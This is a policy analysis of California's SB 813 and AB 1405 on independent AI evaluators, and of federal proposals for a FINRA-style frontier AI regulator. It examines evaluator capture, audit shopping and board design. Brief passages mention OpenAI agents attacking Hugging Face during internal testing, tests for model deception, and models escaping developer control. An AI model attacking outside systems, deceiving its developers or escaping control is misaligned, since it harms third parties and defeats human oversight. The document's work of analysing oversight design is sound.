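With SB 813, California's legislature set out to decide who may check an AI system and what the developer should gain from passing. The bill started in March 2025 as a plan for private regulators whose approval would protect a developer from lawsuits. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers no such protection and doesn't require anyone to hire an evaluator. Developers therefore have less to gain from a captured evaluator, but a developer that wants an audit can still choose who does it.

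### Private regulators that compete

The idea behind the first version is a "regulatory market", proposed by Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed it because legislatures know too little to write detailed rules for AI, and companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

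Suppose a state decides that self-driving cars may cause no more than one serious injury per 10 million miles. One regulator tests the cars in simulation, and another sends inspectors to ride in them. Car makers will prefer whichever costs less. But a regulator loses its licence if the cars it approved exceed that limit, so a cheaper test helps the regulator only if it still catches unsafe cars.

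This works only if the state can observe the outcome. Road injuries are common enough to count, but a catastrophe caused by AI would be rare. If a lenient regulator approved five models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, there would still be about a 60% chance of no disaster in ten years. The state would therefore need to judge the regulator's methods before anything went wrong, which takes much of the technical knowledge it had hoped to get from the regulators.

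### A certificate that blocked lawsuits

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill called the private regulators "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 text, an applicant would send California's attorney general a plan for certifying AI models and applications. The attorney general would assess the plan, the applicant's staff and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, and would have to designate at least one MRO. Each designation would last three years.

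Certification was voluntary, but it would protect developers from nearly all claims for injury or property damage unless they caused the harm intentionally. It would also protect companies that used the certified product. The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

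Unlike Hadfield and Clark's model, the bill set no measurable outcome, only "acceptable mitigation of risk". This made capture easier, because an MRO could relax its tests without missing any target. A certificate would also be very valuable to a developer even if the test was poor. The committee warned of a "race to the bottom", because MROs competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards, as credit rating agencies did.

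The attorney general would have had little control over this. The bill barred changes to an MRO's plan and let each MRO audit its own independence. The attorney general could have revoked a designation if, for example, a certified model caused significant harm, but would have learned of most problems from the MRO's own reports.

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the necessary expertise. That may well be right, but an organisation that promotes a licensing scheme and then applies for a licence has an interest in conditions it can meet. Three consumer and children's groups that jointly opposed the bill doubted that any American organisation other than Fathom could qualify.

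There was a reasonable case for rewarding developers, since the scheme was voluntary and they might not take part otherwise. Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill thought it would encourage companies to meet current best practice while letting independent experts update the standards faster than a government agency could. The three groups replied that if AI needed regulating, the legislature should impose requirements, as it does for other products that can cause substantial harm.

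Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members earn their living by suing on behalf of injured people, also objected to the shield. Its argument was sound despite this financial interest. A court could already consider a developer's compliance with a good standard, so the shield would mainly matter when the standard was bad.

Industry groups also opposed the bill, so it is hard to call the shield simply the industry's own project. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted a state body with more technical expertise than the attorney general's office. TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that MROs would leave out industry's views, and it preferred established bodies such as ISO.

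In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. An injured person could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, and companies that only used the product would no longer be protected. The attorney general would also write conflict-of-interest rules requiring MROs to report on their directors, donors and income from certification. These changes made capture harder, because a certificate was now worth less to a developer and outsiders could see more about who paid the MRO.

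### The commission that legislators dropped

By January 2026 the bill had replaced the attorney general with a proposed California AI Standards and Safety Commission, and the MROs with independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no legal protection among the bill's provisions, although its cost estimate still mentions the presumption. IVOs would still certify products and could now adopt regulations "as necessary". That would have given these private evaluators more formal power than MROs had, so a company that captured an IVO could have influenced the rules as well as its own test result.

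Fathom defended the new version by comparing IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, and to LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. It argued that sector experts working with a state's authority can update their methods faster than a legislature can. TechNet complained that the bill still lacked clear incentives and sufficient safeguards. By then, EFF, one of the groups that had walked out of the facial recognition talks, also opposed the bill.

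The June version gave more of the work to the commission, which would write the standards itself and leave private auditors to apply them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists the commission's seven seats. Two were for companies that develop or use AI, one large and one small. The other five were for an academic, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board. The companies would have needed two more votes for a simple majority, so the rule balanced the seats fairly well.

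The governor, however, would have appointed five of the seven members. Encode, an AI advocacy group, asked for the legislature to share that power so that no single branch of government had undue influence. McNerney agreed to let the speaker of the Assembly choose the civil society member and a Senate committee choose the workers' representative. A separate amendment partly reversed this by replacing the president of the accountancy board with a practising accountant appointed by the governor, who would then still have chosen a majority of four. The accountant would also have represented a profession that hoped to sell AI audits.

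The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to oversee standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, which gives the public notice and a chance to comment. The Assembly committee's analysis suggested adding staff or creating working groups that would report to the commission.

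By the end of August the bill no longer included the commission, and the Senate approved the final text 37 to 0. The law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which reports to the governor and must convene working groups. The change addresses the Chamber's complaint about seven people, but that doesn't show that the Chamber caused it.

| Version | Who would choose the evaluators | What a developer would gain |
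|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Protection from most injury and property claims |
| April 2025 | Attorney general, with conflict-of-interest rules | A presumption of due care |
| January 2026 | State commission | A certificate |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit that a court can consider |
| September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit that a court can consider |

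Officials make the agency's decisions, so companies can't outvote anyone there. But the final version also removed the guaranteed seats for workers and civil society, and it left a single agency under the governor in charge of designation. CAISSI's experience shows that an evaluator can lose its independence to politicians as well as to companies.

### What the law requires of an evaluator

Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must describe its staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency then considers whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts and can manage its conflicts of interest. The law requires the agency to "consider" these criteria but lets it decide how strictly to apply them.

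An IVO must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. It may charge that company "reasonable market rates", but it can't accept a contract that makes payment depend on the result. A developer therefore can't offer $1 million for a pass and $200,000 for a fail, though it can still pay $1 million regardless of the result and hire a different IVO the next year.

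The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. They have to cover:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- false statements in its application, reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- poor records
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The law sets no expiry date for a designation, whereas the 2025 bill would have required an MRO to reapply every three years. An expiry date would have been useful because an agency can decline to renew a mediocre evaluator more easily than it can prove misconduct. The law also omits the bill's specific power to act after a certified model caused significant harm, though the agency could probably treat such a failure as evidence of incompetence.

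Each IVO has to send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes relevant changes in its governance and funding. The IVO may remove trade secrets and security information, but it has to explain each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. It doesn't have to report how many systems it passed or failed, the figure that would help most to spot a lenient evaluator.

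The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Requiring competitors is sensible because rivals can check one another. The law does not require a place for consumer groups or trade unions. It only lists them among those the agency should consult "as appropriate", but the agency could still invite them to the working groups.

### What an audit is worth in court

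If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law makes a company's audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, provided the audit followed a standard identified under the law. A jury might accept the audit as evidence that the developer was careful, or still find the developer negligent. This is close to what Consumer Attorneys of California said courts could do before the law existed.

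In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm calls the exact meaning of this provision unclear but suggests that an audit may count in a company's favour. An audit could also count against the company. If an auditor warned that a model could leak medical records and the developer released it unchanged, a patient suing over a leak would want to show the jury the auditor's report.

The weaker legal benefit reduces the damage a captured evaluator could do. Under the first version, one bad certificate could have defeated every ordinary injury claim about a product. Now each injured person can challenge the audit in court, and the evaluator may have to defend its methods against a hostile expert. However, fewer developers may volunteer for an audit because it offers them so little legal benefit.

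### Who may call themselves an AI auditor

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires for its AI system. IVO status is an optional extra for auditors that can show expertise in assessing risk.

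As Mondaq describes AB 1405, an auditor must turn down work if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't audit its own earlier work, so a firm couldn't design a developer's safety controls and then approve them. It also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of that audit at the developer within the past 12 months. That waiting period covers moves from a developer to an auditor, so it would not have prevented the leaks to KPMG, which involved people moving from a regulator to a firm it inspected.

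Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must state the audit's results and limits. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically meet some of the independence and reporting rules. That avoids duplication, but accountancy rules don't ensure that an accountant knows how to test an AI model.

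AB 1405 doesn't settle who pays evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess and that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Why the deadlines moved

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its rules. On 18 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which shortened the timetable. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency must publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send Newsom expert recommendations on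 stronger laws.

The new date for the criteria is eight months earlier, which is a gain because models change quickly. But the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, and the agency then has four months to finish. A tenants' group worried about AI tools that screen renters may not have read a draft before the criteria are final. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing drafts early and reviewing the criteria after a year. The law already requires regular reviews but doesn't say how often.

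### Trying three evaluators and showing one pass

Suppose California designates three IVOs, and a developer has an unsafe model. The strictest IVO would pass it 20% of the time, the second 30% and the most lenient 50%. If the developer knows their reputations and hires the most lenient, the model has a 50% chance of passing.

The developer can do better by hiring all three evaluators and publishing only a pass. This fails only if all three catch the problem. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%, so the unsafe model gets at least one pass 72% of the time, compared with 50% if the developer hires only the most lenient evaluator.

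In practice, the evaluators' errors would probably overlap, because they may use the same benchmarks and miss the same flaws. If the stricter evaluators wrongly passed only models that the lenient one also wrongly passed, trying all three would give the developer the same 50% chance as trying the lenient one alone. The developer's actual chance would probably be between 50% and 72%.

SB 813 has no rule against trying several evaluators or keeping a failed audit private, though several of its other rules help a little. The ban on payment by result stops a developer from paying for a pass, but the evaluator in the example is lenient without such a payment. The agency could suspend an evaluator that falls below appropriate standards, but it would have to notice first, and the annual reports don't include pass rates. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports for ten years, so the report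 of a failed audit should still exist if the agency investigates or someone sues.

Two changes would deal with the problem more directly:

- The state could assign one evaluator at random. The chance of a false pass would then be the average of the three, about 33%, and strict evaluators would no longer lose business for being strict.
- The law could require a developer to publish every audit it commissions. If it hired all three, an unsafe model would get three passes only 3% of the time, and otherwise the public would see at least one failure.

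Assigning evaluators and publishing their results both have drawbacks. An assigned evaluator may know little about the kind of system it has to test, and officials who choose evaluators by hand could send the harshest one to a company they dislike. Publication would expose some good models to unfair suspicion. If three evaluators each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the model has a 27% chance of at least one failure. A developer might reasonably respond by commissioning only one audit, from the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, so publication works better together with assignment.

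### What the November panel recommended

Newsom published the experts' recommendations on 18 November. Hadfield was one of the four, alongside Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Their proposal is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original model than any version of SB 813 was, because companies would have to use an evaluator and the state would specify what the evaluator should check for.

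They also recommended that the state license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluators to developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. METR has an interest here because it wants to be able to criticise developers without losing access, but evaluators rarely admit publicly to feeling such pressure.

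Another recommendation is to add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This could help university researchers, but it would also make each audit more expensive. The higher price could deter developers while audits remain voluntary, though it would matter little if they were compulsory.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks, so they would not directly help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. However, the experts argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

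### Where the developers stand

Legislative staff listed the bill's supporters and opponents in April 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. None of the lists includes Anthropic, OpenAI or BSA, a software trade group. Anthropic and OpenAI did, however, publicly support Illinois's SB 315, which the state's legislature passed in 2026. That bill would require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. Their support suggests that they would accept compulsory audits, at least when they choose the auditor.

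In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a national framework that goes further than California's law in several respects, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator and give it their unredacted risk reports and most capable models. The evaluator would publish its view of whether the developer's risk assessment was right and its redactions were justified. It could generally publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not have to depend on any one developer.

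These are good rules, although in October Anthropic reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. It may argue that a national law would protect its secrets in ways that a private contract can't. It could still follow much of its own proposal without waiting for Congress or California. Anthropic responded positively but in general terms to the November recommendations, and did not say whether the state should assign its evaluators.

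As of early December 2026, no organisation holds IVO status and the voluntary law has not yet taken effect. Compulsory testing, licences and assigned evaluators would need new legislation, which legislators could introduce from 7 December. Roughly three in four Californians said in a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring that the government should require testing of advanced models. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who opposed the sale of .org as attorney general, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut down dangerous models, but his promise did not cover who chooses the evaluators.

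## Would a FINRA-style body for frontier AI be independent?

California's law lets a developer hire any designated evaluator. Several federal proposals from 2026 would send every frontier developer to a single examiner modelled on FINRA, the private regulator that brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI version might have about a dozen. So few companies, all of them rich, could find it fairly easy to control their only examiner.

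### The proposals from April to July

Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, made an early case for a FINRA-style body on 29 April in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). He argued that companies that test their models for longer lose customers to competitors because they release later. If one body bound every frontier developer to the same rules, no company would fall behind by obeying them.

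Thomas wanted Congress to make membership compulsory and create an agency to supervise the body. The agency would appoint the Frontier Model Forum as that body. Every major developer except xAI had already joined this industry group. Each member firm would get a board seat, alongside independent directors. The body could fine a developer, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, put a developer out of business.

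On 25 June, Google proposed a similar body, which it called a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes a board of independent directors and industry representatives, but doesn't give the number of each. Outside auditors would at first check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework, and tests against common standards would come later. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), the post announcing the plan.

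The best-known plan came on 14 July from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an American "Standards Body" under federal oversight:

- Industry would provide most of the money, to pay for skilled staff and the computing power that large tests need.
- The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.
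- The body would choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models.
- Developers would voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
- Developers would help to design the early tests. Later the body would write secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.
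- Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

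Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Bloomberg's sources said both Silicon Valley and Wall Street would play a larger part in setting safety standards (Claims Journal, 2026). Banks could be useful members because, like a boiler insurer, they lose money when the product is unsafe. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the draft. It was still unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

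At the end of July, Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) revised his earlier design and filled in many details the others had left open.

| Plan | Who pays | Who sits on the board | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Developers | One member per developer, plus independents | A new federal agency |
| Google, June | Industry | Independents and industry, in unstated proportions | An existing department, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy |
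| Hassabis, July | Mostly industry | A majority of independents | The federal government, with no agency named |
| Bessent draft, July | Unclear | Unclear | The SEC |
| Thomas, July | Companies that supply computing power | Two or three more independents than industry members | An agency built from part of CAISI |

### Speed, talent and predictability

Rivals who seldom agree praised Hassabis's plan. Kahn lists Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman, along with David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology. Sacks thought such a body would be better than direct government regulation. The companies' enthusiasm isn't evidence of capture, and they have some good arguments.

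The best argument for a private body is probably that it could use industry fees to pay market salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. At that price, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for about ten engineers and leave nothing for computers.

It could also move faster than a government department, and much faster than a formal standards committee. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every three months. In Thomas's April plan, small changes to a test could take effect at once, and the supervising agency would have a period in which to suspend them.

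Supporters also say that a FINRA-style body would make regulation more predictable for developers. After June's export controls, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its best models with no established procedure to follow. But any regulator that publishes its rules can offer predictability, whether or not industry has seats on its board. The administration could have started by publishing its confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release it in September.

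Thomas answers the fear of capture by comparing his plan with the present system, in which companies influence AI policy through private lobbying. The June executive order supports him. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asked developers for a month's access to new models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* said that Trump had put off signing the 90-day version after objections from industry, including from Sacks. If so, the companies helped cut the review period by two thirds without a seat on any board. A formal body would at least have to propose such a change publicly and take comments.

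### Who would pay

FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion comes from thousands of firms, so hardly any of them could hurt it by leaving. If a dozen developers funded an AI body, the average member would supply about 8% of its money, and the largest would probably supply much more.

Nguyen and colleagues think the closest parallel is the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the borrowers they rated. The parallel fits the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan quite well, because a developer that disliked its results could stop providing models and money. It fits less well once membership is compulsory, because the developer couldn't switch to a more lenient evaluator.

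Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work according to who pays for it. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, the benchmark consortium. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation that handles classified work, with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

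This seems affordable, because writing a specification takes far less computing power than running the tests. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the outside money would come from. If Congress provides it, politicians gain some of the leverage that companies lose. A foundation could provide it instead, though it may have strong views of its own about AI.

Thomas's July plan would charge the companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. Congress would set minimum and maximum rates. Google and Microsoft both supply computing power and develop AI, so the body would still get some of its money from companies it examines. But neither company could threaten to withhold its share, and the minimum rate would prevent the industry from underfunding the body.

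### Who would appoint the board

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In his essay, he does not specify who would choose them, which may matter more than how many there are.

Under Thomas's July plan, a new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. On a board of seven independents and five industry members, three industry members could block anyone they considered too strict. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but after several rounds of appointments, the board might contain only independents whom the industry is comfortable with. The industry couldn't choose independents on its own, because the sitting independents and the supervising agency could also veto candidates.

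The government could instead appoint every board member, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, which oversees auditors. Thomas resists this because the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. He would let only the board remove its own members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. The White House removed CAISI's director after a few days in the job, which suggests that Thomas's concern is justified.

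A mixture of appointers would probably be safer than either method. Congress could let different officials fill different seats, as California's legislators planned for the commission they later dropped. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments. They warn that a public-member majority can lose its value over time if its members develop conflicts of interest, a problem they call "composition drift".

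Independence is also hard to define in this field. FINRA asks whether a public governor has a material business relationship with a member firm. A professor whose laboratory depends on computing power donated by a developer might pass that test, even though the developer could stop much of the laboratory's research by withdrawing it. Congress would have to write its own definition. It should also require an independent majority by statute, because FINRA is now asking the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones.

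### Who would control access to the models

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would hand over models "up to 30 days" before release. Because that is a maximum, a developer could comply by handing over a model two days before release. In the voluntary stage, it wouldn't have to hand over anything.

A review before release may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. In August, Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to Bessent about the lack of federal oversight of unreleased models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Thomas would require even models used only inside a company to pass safety tests. Nguyen and colleagues would have developers commit money and access together for several years, including to internal systems, so that no company could quietly withdraw its money or access.

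Google's plan would give outsiders much less. Auditors would see a standard set of documents, such as developers' descriptions of their own models, called model cards. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Google says these limits would protect trade secrets and sensitive security findings. They would also make it easy to miss a serious problem. If a developer ran ten safety tests and its model card mentioned only the eight that went well, an auditor who saw nothing else would have no reason to ask about the other two. The SEC would hardly have learned why Nasdaq's spreads were so wide if it had seen only documents that the dealers had chosen.

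Secret tests would help if they stayed secret, but the leaks from the PCAOB to KPMG show that this is hard to guarantee. Hassabis would introduce them only after the body had built up its own expertise. Until then, developers would know a good deal about the tests, so a string of passes would be little evidence of whether the process worked.

Yet the early results are supposed to show when the process is good enough to become compulsory. Hassabis sets no date for this and doesn't say who would decide. Measurement is so unsettled that a reluctant developer could argue for years that the tests weren't yet "robust". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but says that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. The history of FINRA's predecessor isn't reassuring. Joseph Hoefer, who works for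 a lobbying firm and supports the plan, points out in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act.

Congress could schedule participation to become compulsory after, say, two years unless legislators voted to delay it. Companies that wanted more time would then have to ask for it in public.

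### Who could overrule the body

Hassabis would put his proposed body under federal oversight, but he doesn't list the government's powers. Under Thomas's July plan, which does list them, the supervising agency would approve every rule before it took effect and hear appeals against penalties. It could also ask the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The European Commission has a similar power under the AI Act. Thomas expects this threat to keep the industry working on the rules, since it would prefer to draft them itself.

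A supervisor can't use such powers well if it can't tell a good test from a bad one. The SEC has decades of experience with self-regulatory bodies, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. The SEC also let Nasdaq's dealers keep spreads wide for years, though it understood that market far better than it understands AI. Thomas would build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models and keep it in the Commerce Department, which he admits tends to favour industry.

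A strong supervising agency brings back the danger of political control. Thomas would let the agency edit rules only within the subjects Congress had assigned to the body. The agency would have to give reasons, which a court could review. Hoefer would also have the body expire after five years unless it convinced Congress that it had improved security without becoming a cartel. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

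The power to coordinate a slowdown needs the closest supervision, and the final decision should belong to officials who have no model to sell. If one developer has just released a new model and its nearest rival is a month away from a better one, a six-month pause would protect the first developer's lead. The pause might also be necessary for safety, and an outsider who saw only the vote couldn't tell whether it was. Competitors that agree to hold back their products would normally risk breaking antitrust law, so Thomas wants Congress to make an exception for safety.

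### Startups and open-source projects

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that critics fear rules that make AI safer would also entrench these companies.

Thomas thinks there is little danger that the cost of certification would keep competitors out, because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. This is convincing for a company that trains a frontier model from scratch. If certification cost $20 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion project. But a startup might spend $5 million adapting a powerful model that someone else had published, and the same certificate would then cost four times as much as the work.

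Hassabis would exempt startups and academics whose models fall below the frontier, and his board would include open-source representatives. How much the exemption helps depends on who sets the benchmarks. A low threshold would impose the process on small rivals. If the threshold rises with the best models, however, a model could become exempt without becoming any less dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber abilities, and worse biological ones, could be in open-source models within 18 months, and those models might escape testing if the threshold had risen by then. It would make more sense to tie the threshold to a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen.

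Thomas and Hoefer would both prevent members from setting the threshold. Thomas would have the supervising agency set it. He also proposes a public register of approved open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with public funding for the first test so that a volunteer project could take part without paying for an audit. However, companies that used open-weight models would have no say in the body that wrote the rules for everyone else.

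### Rival designs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block dangerous models from the day it opens. Industry would not sit on its board or fund it, and there would be no voluntary stage first. But the agency would have to hire scarce experts on government salaries, and it would answer to a White House that has already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

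Sam Altman has proposed an American-led international forum, which he compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify companies and countries, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. An international body fits the problem better because a dangerous model can do harm anywhere, but it is the hardest to create. Nguyen and colleagues expect that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept even an evaluator that American companies fund.

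The Cato Institute would split the job among several private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in the subject. A body for hacking might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a common minimum and decide which models the system covers. Private experts would write and run the tests, while a public agency would make or quickly review any decision to punish a developer or block a model.

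Capturing several bodies is harder than capturing one, and the agencies could compare their results to find a lenient evaluator. But Cato concedes that developers might look for the most lenient one. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its own developer, also don't obviously fall to either cybersecurity or health officials, so CAISI would have to handle them with very little money.

On 16 September, a coalition of 20 organisations wrote to the Senate asking Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also asked for compulsory independent audits and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The signatories included groups that don't specialise in AI, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies.

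Under Thomas's plan the government would approve every rule, but the private body would usually write the first draft. The coalition would probably not accept this. The boiler code dispute showed that the person who drafts an answer can decide a great deal before anyone reviews it. Control of the agenda matters as well. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google's FARO would deal with threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and leave matters such as privacy and jobs to other laws. A narrow remit is defensible, since one body can't be expert in everything, but the public may not trust an evaluator that never looks at the harms most people expect to face.

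### What exists now

By early December the government had not set up a FINRA-style body. It had a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company promised four things, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes the text at length:

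- internal controls on its models
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them as well
- an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord falls short of the FINRA-style plans on all four tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The auditor reports to a committee of the company it audits, none of the four promises covers publication, and no agency can overrule the result. The six signatories also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices". They are thus doing much of a self-regulatory organisation's work without its independent members or supervisor. They accepted in the text that turning the steps into law might later make sense.

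Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has coordinated federal AI policy since October. He chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows how an agency supervises FINRA. He also runs the intelligence agencies, which makes it harder to keep safety testing separate from their interests.

Anthropic has turned its June framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review the largest developers and have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or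 the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

This is much weaker than the agency Amodei described, which could block a release itself. The judge would protect a company from a president with a grudge, which Anthropic has reason to want after June. But the judge would have to assess a technical emergency quickly, perhaps with most of the evidence coming from the developer's own experts. The bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could affect California's new system before it has designated anyone.

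The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would give the government more power. That month, he and Democrat Lori Trahan also released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop building, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to override only state laws that are less strict and to require audits of AI systems that help build new ones.

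Other members of Congress have their own plans:

- Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senator Mark Warner would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models.
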